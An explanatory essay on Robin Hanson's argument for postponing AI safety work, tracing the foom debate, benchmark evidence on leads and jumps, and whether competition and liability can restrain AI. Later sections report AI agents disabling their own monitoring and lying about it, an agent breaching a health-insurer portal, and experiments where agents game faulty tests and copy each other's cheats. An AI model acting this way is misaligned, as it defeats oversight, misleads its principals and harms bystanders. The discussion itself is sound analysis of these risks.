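# Robin Hanson's "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?" and the case for delaying AI safety work

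## What Hanson argued in 2022 and whom he was answering

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems doing what the people responsible for them intend. For most of the field's history that meant thinking about systems nobody had yet built, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of this work makes sense so far ahead. On 23 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the economist Robin Hanson took the sceptical side in a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, under the title *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* He argued that people should put off most of the work until they can study concrete, risky systems, and should save the money in the meantime. (Some lists date the post to 30 June, among them the one that Hanania gives in *Robin Hanson Says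 You're Going to Live*, but readers were already posting forum links to *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on 26 June.)

Hanson has been an associate professor of economics at George Mason University since 1999. He is known for his work on prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and for *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by software copies of scanned human brains. So he accepts that machines will one day do most mental work, but he has doubts about how that will happen.

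### The 2008 debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson worked out much of his position in an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. They debated in several dozen posts in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. The institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

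The subject was a scenario they called "foom", in which one AI system, at first weak and barely noticed, improves itself within days or weeks until it is stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Yudkowsky (2008) thought something like this was likely. In *Hard Takeoff*, he illustrated self-improvement with a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains at a constant rate, y = mt, where y is total gain, m is the rate and t is time. An investor who reinvests the interest in more bonds gets dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Humans have improved science and technology with brains that stayed much the same, whereas an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking also gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky expected this process either to stall, because each improvement yields too little to produce the next, or to speed up too fast for people to follow.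 A pace between these two would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered improbable.

The equation does not support that conclusion. As a reader objected under the post, m can take any value, and a small m gives growth that stays slow for a long time. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could calculate the course of a takeoff, and he had other reasons to expect a jump. He thought a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also took the step from chimpanzee to human as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold beyond which a mind becomes far more powerful.

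Hanson answered that innovation does not usually work this way. He asked readers to imagine a firm, UberTool, that improves its own tools in private, uses them to make better tools, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computer tools could help build better computer tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky objected that Engelbart's inventions had done little to speed up the engineering behind the next inventions.

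This stemmed from a disagreement about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Hanson wrote that the best competitor can pull far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, but that the gap stays small when know-how leaks and firms share standards. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week, which he put at sixty doublings (twenty orders of magnitude is closer to sixty-six). Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million.

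Yudkowsky did not accept those figures. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it mastered nanotechnology, and more after that. A foom that took two years would support his argument as well as one that took a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

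A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that is too short for institutions to react. Foom is its extreme form, in which a single system pulls ahead of all others. Hanson thought history gave some reason to watch for a transition in the next century, lasting several years, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster, but he did not believe that one project would leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky objected that AIs that stay level with one another might still leave humans behind together, and might then find it easy to agree to cut humans out. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by exterminating people.

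The speed of takeoff affects when safety work should be done because it determines how much people can learn by trial and error. If progress is gradual, researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to respond. Researchers facing a sudden takeoff would have to work out the theory beforehand, without experiments to guide them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later history of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that people who expect a slow takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right in advance.

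### "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now"

Hanson went further in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), arguing that without foom, society at large had little reason to make a great effort so early. He wrote that AI risk had become "something of an industry" by August 2017, yet he could find almost no recent discussion of how likely foom was.

Hanson compared AI to organisations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individuals, and in his view smarter too, and any of them can escape the control of its owners or citizens. The people in charge have good reason to prevent this, because they could lose their investment and face lawsuits and retaliation. Outsiders rely on law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain organisations, and seldom need to approve their actions in advance or understand their inner motives. Hanson saw no reason why these methods should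 stop working once organisations used AI, and he thought people in 2017 knew too little about future systems to improve on these methods.

Foom would change this, because the rest of the world could not restrain a system more powerful than itself. Safety would then depend on how the system's makers had designed it at the start. But Hanson argued that believing in foom, which he allowed could take anywhere from hours to months, requires expecting a small team to become better at stealing resources or at innovating than everyone else put together, including rival AI teams. It is not enough to expect very smart machines, to expect them soon, or to expect an economy of them to grow much faster than today's.

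He recognised one other motive for a large effort now, which was to keep all future generations, human or artificial, under the control of the present one. He thought this would be very hard to do and not obviously worth doing. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that he had overlooked people such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who considered the work urgent even though he did not think foom highly likely.

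### The 2022 post

Five years later such people still puzzled him, and he addressed *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* to them as much as to Yudkowsky. He admitted he had read only a small fraction of what others had written on the subject and asked readers to show him what he was missing.

Hanson starts with the future he would expect if AI behaves like earlier broad categories of technology, such as energy or transport. In that future, many competing suppliers offer systems of similar ability at similar prices. Abilities rise gradually, and no faster than customers can put them to use. The systems are about as specialised as human workers are now, and AI firms differ mainly in the tasks their systems do. People deal with most problems as they appear. Hanson estimated that AI made up less than 5 per cent of the economy in 2022, and he thought people had only vague ideas of what AI systems would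 look like once they made up a much larger share.

Next he asks how such systems could do harm. People mostly help and hurt one another through familiar roles, such as employer and worker, citizen and politician, or rival armies. Hanson expects AIs that take over these roles to do harm through them too, and competition to limit that harm as it does today, when workers can change employers and armies face other armies. AIs may be smarter than people, but in his view they will have AI rivals, and people will have AI advisers.

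Hanson then turns to loss of control, a state in which an AI system no longer answers to the people responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the taxi firm will soon notice and replace it. Hanson grants that an AI running the whole firm, or an army, might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies. But investors and governments already face the danger that human managers and generals will seize control. He calls such seizures coups and thinks the usual defences mostly suffice. He also thinks one owner's loss of a firm does little to threaten the owners of others. Where bystanders are at risk, as with cars, planes and nuclear plants, he would rely on liability, with insurance to cover the victims' losses. In 2008 he had compared AI developers to the owners of pit bulls, who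 should keep such dogs only if they can pay for the injuries.

Hanson therefore advised waiting. He argued that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how they worked, and that in 2022 nobody had that knowledge about AIs doing jobs in which loss of control would matter. Money invested now would also pay for far more analysis later, a point he had made in 2019 in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

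Hanson then turned to the people who expect AI to break the pattern, naming Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*. As he read them, they thought a few breakthroughs would give the first team to find them a system far more capable than any other. He replied that although progress in a narrow technology often comes in jumps, jumps in many narrow fields add up to smoother change across a wide one, and "mental tasks" is an even wider category than energy or transport. He added that the machine learning systems of the day were fairly close to one another in ability, were improving gradually and showed no sign of mounting a coup. He also found it quite implausible that many AGIs might merge into a single system and so escape the checks of competition, as Yudkowsky had suggested.

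Towards the end, Hanson lists three common worries about AI. The first two are that it will displace workers and that it will lead to coups. On the first, he had noted earlier that over two decades, more automated jobs saw no average change in wages or number of workers. The third worry is that the world may be stable only because of a fragile mix of culture, habits and institutions, which AI could upset by speeding up change. He calls fears of this sort reasonable, but points out that people have also voiced them about immigration, rebellious youth, genetic engineering and social media. He closes by asking readers why AI advances would be so much lumpier than earlier ones that they justify very early work on control and, if they would not be, why that work is a priority now.

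### The argument in premises

Hanson does not number his steps, but the argument comes down to these:

1. AI will advance as earlier broad technologies did, gradually and through many competing suppliers.
2. Competition, law and liability will limit the harm that AI systems do, including the harm from loss of control.
3. Work on control needs the details of real systems, and money saved now will buy more of that work later.

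Therefore most of the work should wait until concrete, risky systems exist.

The rest of Hanson's argument depends on AI advancing gradually. Competition restrains a system only while it has rivals of comparable strength, and liability deters only while courts and insurers can still make somebody pay. Waiting for details makes sense only if risky but manageable systems arrive first and leave time for study. Even the case for saving depends on having that time, because savings can't help if a foom is over in three weeks.

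Gradual progress does not guarantee that the rest of Hanson's argument holds. AI could improve in small steps and still do harm that law and competition fail to contain. Delaying safety research would then be riskier, though researchers might still learn most from real systems. Or early theory might prove useful without any real system to study, and some of it would then be worth funding even if AI develops as Hanson expects.

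Hanson also takes what forecasters call the outside view, which means he predicts from the record of similar past cases instead of from the details of the case at hand. He places the burden of proof on those who expect AI to depart from that record. One commenter on the forum link complained that he was offering his own argument for safety without engaging the arguments for risk. The complaint describes his method fairly but does not refute his argument, since a strong enough record would justify predicting from it by default. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether energy and transport are the right comparison.

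Hanson told an audience in 2011 that foom was possible, "just not very likely", and in 2022 he had no objection to groups with small budgets exploring scenarios with correspondingly small chances. He objected that so many people who take the long-term future seriously had made foom their default scenario. He also thought developers should look after their own systems. In 2017 he wrote that anyone who introduces an innovation should consider whether it raises the risk of losing control.

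### Two meanings of delay

"Delay" can refer to two proposals. Hanson recommends waiting, which means postponing most safety work and saving the resources while AI development continues. Slowing AI means deliberately holding back development, often so that safety work can catch up. Someone could accept that control work needs real systems and, for that reason, want developers to go slowly once those systems appear.

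Hanson argues that people who worry about cultural drift should try to slow change in general and not focus so much on AI. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he said this might involve giving up change altogether or creating central powers strong enough to control it worldwide. Under his own proposal, developers would owe only the care and liability he thinks they already owe. He sets no date for the waiting to end. That depends on when people can see in some detail how AIs do jobs in which losing control of them would matter.

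## Does AI progress come in small steps or sudden leaps?

The word "gradual" in Hanson's first premise covers speed, jumps and leads. Speed is how much AI improves in a year. Jumps are unusually large advances that arrive all at once. A lead is the distance between the best project and its rivals. A dozen firms could all improve very fast without any of them pulling ahead, and one firm could come to dominate a slow-moving field by making a single big discovery.

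In a post on Overcoming Bias from around 2018, Hanson agreed with most AI risk researchers that change would be rapid once AI could replace nearly all workers. In a 2023 post, which the podcast host Liron Shapira quotes in his reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson described a transition of roughly a decade to an economy that might double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. But he still doubts, as he did in 2008, that one AI project would get far ahead of the others. Jumps in progress matter to him because a very large one could create such a lead.

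### The aggregation argument

Part of Hanson's case against large jumps is arithmetic. If mental work consists of 100 equally weighted task areas, each with its own AI system, a breakthrough that improves one system by 50 per cent raises the average by only 0.5 per cent. Other areas have their breakthroughs at other times, so the average climbs fairly evenly. If yearly gains in the areas are independent, each with standard deviation σ, the average gain over n areas has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which is σ/10 for 100 areas.

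The calculation depends on the systems being separate, and *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* assumes AIs about as specialised as human workers. If one general model did the work in all 100 areas instead, the same 50 per cent improvement to that model would raise the average by 50 per cent.

Real systems fall somewhere between these cases, because a better model helps with some tasks more than others. If gains in any two areas have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 100 areas and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 0.71σ, so averaging removes less than a third of the variation, and adding more areas removes little more.

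Hanson had considered the possibility of general systems in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a response to a report by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler expected powerful AI to consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that such services would come first, but thought a single general system would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task from data had already beaten systems that engineers had divided into parts.

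Hanson compared this expectation with Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Firms tend to make in-house what they must coordinate closely and buy the rest. This limits their size, and he expected similar limits for AI. He granted that machine learning systems had less visible structure than the software they replaced, but he thought it a vast exaggeration to conclude that much more capable systems would have little internal structure.

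He also proposed a test of whether AI research advances in unusually big steps. In most fields, citations follow nearly the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning depended on a few huge discoveries, Hanson would expect its citations to be more unequal than those in other fields, and he predicted that they were not. He noted that the test would miss bigger advances if citations depended on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on its size, since every field might then look alike, but he thought this unlikely.

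A commenter on the post objected that research can proceed in small steps while the ability people care about arrives in a jump. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb. Each alone left the explosive yield at zero, but together they took it to 22 kilotons.

### "Foom Update"

In May 2022, a month before his post on waiting, Hanson considered in *Foom Update* whether recent AI systems should change his mind. These systems performed impressively on a wide range of tasks, using fairly simple designs, enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets. He concluded that they gave little support to foom, because they had done "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement and the best of them were not much better than the second and third best.

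The top AI systems are close to one another, which is evidence against one gaining a large lead. They also haven't been improving themselves, which is evidence against the mechanism that was supposed to produce both such a lead and extremely fast progress. Hanson called all of this weak evidence because he thought highly capable general AI was still a long way off and might look quite different from these systems.

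One reader suggested that Hanson was looking for the wrong kind of self-improvement. The reader said AI tools were making it easier for people to design and test new AI, and called this "human-assisted foom". This loop can speed up progress without any system rewriting itself.

### Is past growth a poor guide?

Yudkowsky thought a jump had already happened. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero discarded everything people had learned about the game and soon played better than its predecessors. He argued that the speed of this gain looked like foom even without self-improvement. Hanson answered that one large earthquake should not much change estimates of how earthquakes are distributed, though two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky then asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

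He had already objected in 2008 that growth driven by unchanging human brains is a poor guide to AI that improves itself. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira developed the point with an analogy. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could cause human extinction, someone would reason from physics and the likely damage. The fact that earlier economic transitions took longer than an explosion would be irrelevant. Shapira concluded that people need to understand the mechanism before they can tell which historical trend applies.

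Shapira compared AI near human level to a pile of uranium close to the threshold at which each fission triggers, on average, more than one other. The reaction dies out below that threshold and runs away above it. Hanson had noted that fears of automation have recurred about every three decades since the 1930s and have always proved wrong. Shapira thought we could learn nothing from those episodes, because the machines involved were all well below the threshold.

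Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira had called his use of historical rates arbitrary but had offered no other basis for estimating them. Shapira answered that simple designs for very powerful planners probably exist, and that he saw no reason why the path to the first one should be long.

The bomb example shows that we need some reason to expect a trend to continue. But physicists could calculate when uranium would sustain a chain reaction, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Shapira's argument gives us reason to trust the historical record less than Hanson does, but little reason to expect a threshold near human level in particular.

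### The 2024 debate

Shapira and Hanson debated for two hours in July 2024. Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50 per cent, and Hanson put it below 1 per cent.

Much of the argument concerned why humans became so much more powerful than other apes. Hanson credited culture, meaning the ability to work out what is worth copying from others and copy it. Shapira credited the individual brain, which evolution kept enlarging until childbirth became dangerous. If Hanson is right, ability comes from many minds accumulating one another's innovations, and it will be hard for a single system to outgrow the rest of the world. On Shapira's view, a single mind could do so. He added that if the spread of innovations limits growth, as Hanson believes, an AI that can pass a discovery to every part of itself in under a millisecond escapes that limit.

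Hanson agreed that ability could go far beyond the human level, but he doubted that "intelligence" was a single factor that someone could separate from the world economy's general capacity and increase by itself.

Hanson reached his low figure by multiplying the probabilities of several conditions. A weak system has to improve itself by many orders of magnitude, and across many kinds of task. It has to have goals and act on them, escape its makers' control, and end up with values different from theirs. Both its owners and other AIs have to fail to stop it. If these seven conditions were independent and each had a probability of one half, the probability of all seven would be 1 in 128, or about 0.8 per cent.

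Shapira objected that the conditions are not independent, because once a system has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals its makers never intended, their monitoring has probably already failed. He added that a safe outcome can just as easily be broken into a long list of conditions. Hanson accepted that the conditions might be linked, but asked what single event would bring them all about. Shapira's answer was a very large gain in one system's ability, which returned them to their disagreement over leads.

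### How close the leading laboratories are

Leads are now easier to measure because Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI models into a single scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 162.5 points, less than a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Each score had a margin of about three points either way. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, so Moonshot was between four and five months behind.

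Google's best model was then about eight points behind the leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1 and was at most two or three points from the top. They also found that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity.

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI scored it at 174, a jump of five points over the previous record, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. Eight days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

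Which model leads also depends on the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's model at a record 170 in mathematics but at 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

All this supports Hanson on leads. The main gap in the evidence is that Epoch AI can score only the models it can test. If a company kept a much stronger system for its own use, the index would not show that lead, which is the kind that worried Yudkowsky.

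### Jumps and speed

The same index gives mixed evidence on sudden leaps. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models in turn set the record among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The largest step was six points, when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and no later step in that period was much above three. But the arrival of reasoning models was a break in the trend. The best models without this technique had improved by only six points a year, less than half as fast as reasoning models.

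OpenAI could not keep the technique to itself. In January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. It scored higher than both of those models and three points below o1. Hanson had argued that a foom requires one venture to keep others from using its key innovation while it pulls ahead. This important innovation instead sped up the whole field and gave OpenAI a lead of a few months.

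Narrower tests show much bigger jumps. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that it passed 65.5 per cent of the company's coding test, against 45.3 per cent for the next best model. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, an Anthropic model had scored below 10 per cent in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The surge was not limited to Anthropic, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached about 75 per cent.

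The same release raised the record on Epoch AI's broad index by less than a point. The two scales differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the aggregation argument predicts this pattern of large jumps in particular areas and smoother progress overall.

Researchers disagree about how widely such surges occur across ordinary work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found evidence that language models can go from almost always failing at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) warned that workers could be blindsided if this pattern held across the economy, but presented the group's own study as overturning that view. The dispute is about jumps over time and has little bearing on one laboratory's lead over others, since several could go through the same surge together. Even the surges METR described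 take years, which is far too slow for foom.

The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with Hanson's view. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rise was fast, and it also looks like a jump, since Anthropic's table lists both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent. Freelance projects cover many kinds of work, so if AI consisted of separate, specialised systems, as Hanson argues, averaging across projects should have smoothed the increase.

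### One model for many tasks

That picture has not held up well. In 2026, AI firms mostly compete by building general models, and one model now does work that would once have needed many separate systems. During testing, Anthropic used Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, to migrate software, design three electronic devices, solve two open problems in black hole physics and formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An improvement to such a model affects all these fields at once.

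Progress does not reach all task areas equally. The management professor Ethan Mollick counts a system as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that the new model "almost" qualified but fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. In the formula above, the correlation between task areas is therefore less than one but far from zero, so Hanson's averaging still smooths progress somewhat, though much less than it would with a hundred separate systems.

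This weakens his argument about jumps more than his conclusion about leads. Several companies now sell general models of similar ability, a possibility neither side emphasized in 2008.

### Economic effects

AI has improved faster than companies have put it to use. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. The researchers noted that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores, partly because tests favour tasks that are easy to grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

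Cost matters too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues observed that many tasks were already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and expected AI's impact to become even more uneven across the economy. In the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the economist Charles Jones wrote about the delay between technical progress and its economic effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

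These findings about the speed of AI's economic effects fit Hanson's expectation that society will have time to adjust. But they count against another part of his 2022 scenario, in which AI abilities grow no faster than customers can put them to use. If abilities have outpaced use, companies could later adopt them in a rush, and anyone relying on economic data would learn late what the systems can do.

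### AI that does AI research

Hanson's observation about self-improvement has held up least well. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Using AI to help build the next model is also still much closer to the "human-assisted" loop that Hanson's reader described in 2022 than to a system rewriting itself in a weekend.

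The finding is most directly about speed, but faster progress can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two laboratories follow the same exponential path, four months apart. If ability doubles every fifteen years, the leader is ahead by about 1.6 per cent. If it doubles every two months, the same four-month lead gives the leader four times the follower's ability.

Rivals could prevent this by catching up faster as progress speeds up, and AI might help them copy one another's advances as well as make new ones. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 in eight days, but it was already about to release a model of its own and did not have to copy anything. Nobody yet knows how long a laboratory would need to catch up with a rival whose AI did most of the research.

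## Can competition, law and liability keep AI in check?

Hanson's second premise, that competition, law and liability will limit the harm AI does, could fail even if AI improves gradually.

### Losing control as an agency problem

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson compares loss of control over an AI to a coup. He is treating loss of control as an agency problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests and not their own.

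His taxi scheduler is an easy case, because passengers complain within minutes and most of the loss is the firm's own.

Keeping AI in check gets harder if the AI interferes with its owner's ability to notice misbehaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

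Hanson had already argued in *What are reasonable AI fears* that people also deceive when they can get away with it, so we test them in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change. OpenAI found these two cases, which counts in his favour. Readers of the essay objected that such tests will stop working once a system is much more capable than the people testing it.

The army is an even harder case. A government may learn that it has lost control of its army only when the army ignores an order, and by then it can't simply hire another. Rival armies may deter the army from attacking other countries, but they do little to protect citizens at home. Liability doesn't protect them either, because an army that has taken over the courts can't be made to pay damages.

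Hanson replies that a human general poses the same danger. But human coups sometimes succeed, and the defences against them depend partly on the plotters being human. A general needs many officers and soldiers to go along, and any of them may refuse or warn the government. If copies of one AI model filled all those posts, the plotter might not have to persuade anybody. A government could divide the posts among models from competing suppliers, much as some rulers keep rival security forces, but that would work only if the rival AIs would act against one another.

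### Would AIs side with one another?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who in 2021 published a year-by-year story of AI development up to 2026, doubted that competition, law and liability would keep AI in check. In the comments on a forum link to Hanson's post, he wrote that human groups have often fought each other fiercely while cooperating against outsiders. European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided Africa among themselves. Anyone among the colonised who advised relying on the balance of power between European states would have been disastrously wrong.

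Kokotajlo also argued that AIs might at first ally with people against another AI, but that as AIs gained power relative to people, human allies would become less useful and eventually a burden. He added that there might be no rival factions at all, because the AIs could be copies of one model or could have similar values from similar training.

Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had compared people's position to that of horses. Hanson pointed out that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

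Kokotajlo granted that building the AIs gave people a huge advantage, but only if they used it to solve alignment or to limit what AIs could do. To show why it might not be enough that AIs serve people, he told a story about Atlantis, an island with the technology of ancient Greece and large deposits of coal, oil and gold. Europeans discover it in 1500. Cliffs make it impossible to invade, so they come as traders, craftsmen and servants. Atlantean law forbids the natives to learn foreign languages or to understand European ideas, though they may use European tools. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy, including its management and research. Hanson's reasoning implies that the Atlanteans are safe because the change was gradual and the newcomers started out as employees, which Kokotajlo found very hard to believe.

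The odd law represents people's inability to keep up with AI however hard they try. The story depends on it, because the Atlanteans might catch up if they could learn. The story also assumes something Hanson disputes, that the newcomers share homelands, languages and loyalties with one another and not with their employers. This is true of the Europeans, but AIs from competing firms need not share anything of the kind. The story does show that gradual change and the newcomers' junior starting position don't protect anyone by themselves.

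A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made Hanson's point by comparing AIs to smart people, who could band together and defeat everyone else but don't, because they have diverse interests and little sense of belonging to one group. The commenter expected future conflicts to divide people and AIs along lines other than humans against AIs. Someone replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned with people. If they aren't, AIs that fight each other might be no better for humans than AIs that act together.

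People who expect AIs to coordinate well often suggest that AIs could inspect each other's code, or even merge their goals into one. Merged AIs would no longer need the laws that Hanson expects AIs to preserve for their own benefit. Sceptics compare reading another AI's code to judging a business partner from a brain scan. They also point out that software able to copy itself anywhere may be able to break promises easily.

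Carlsmith worried more about law than about coalitions. He thought Hanson assumed too readily that legal and social incentives would keep protecting people once AIs held most of the hard power. He also thought Hanson was too quick to conclude that AIs will have roughly human values because developers will train them to fit into a human economy.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI agents influence one another. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code only to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

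Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record showing each teammate's code and whether it was accepted or rejected. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated. Once it contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw that cheat also cheated.

Catching a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

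Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one agent planted in each network always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

These agents had no common aim and nothing to gain at people's expense, so the experiments are poor evidence for the coalition that Kokotajlo feared. But they do count against the assumption that agents working side by side will fail independently.

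Other results support Hanson. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds instead of 30 per cent. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. An owner who buys from several suppliers may therefore get some protection. However, all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid notes that another study ranked models from the same companies in the opposite order.

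### Who pays when bystanders are hurt?

AI agents with internet access can hurt bystanders, as cars and nuclear plants can, so they belong among the cases Hanson would leave to liability and insurance. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

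The breach was small enough for OpenAI to pay for any damage. The delay is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument, because victims cannot claim compensation for harm they don't know about.

Liability may also fail to deter very large harms. As an essay in the magazine Noema explains, a company that already stands to lose everything has no financial reason to care whether the damage is even greater. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI and law, adds that a catastrophe might leave no working courts to award damages. Both recommend punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes.

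Hanson had proposed something similar in *Foom Liability* (2023) as a compromise with people who rate the danger of foom higher than he does. He reasoned that for every AI that escapes control and kills everyone, there should be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, and more for closer ones, they would also take more care to avoid the worst case.

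Owners would be liable even if they had been careful. The law already applies this standard, called strict liability, to dynamite and pet tigers, because judges find it hard to say how much care is enough. Owners would also have to show that they had insurance. The damages D would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed sum greater than zero and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

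- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it worked across a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M and H are $10 million each and F is 2. The owner would then owe $20 million for an accident with none of these signs, $160 million for one with three, and $5.12 billion for one with all eight. Hanson left M and F open so that people who disagree about the risk could argue over those two numbers. Yudkowsky said that if governments enforced the scheme worldwide, "I could see it actually helping."

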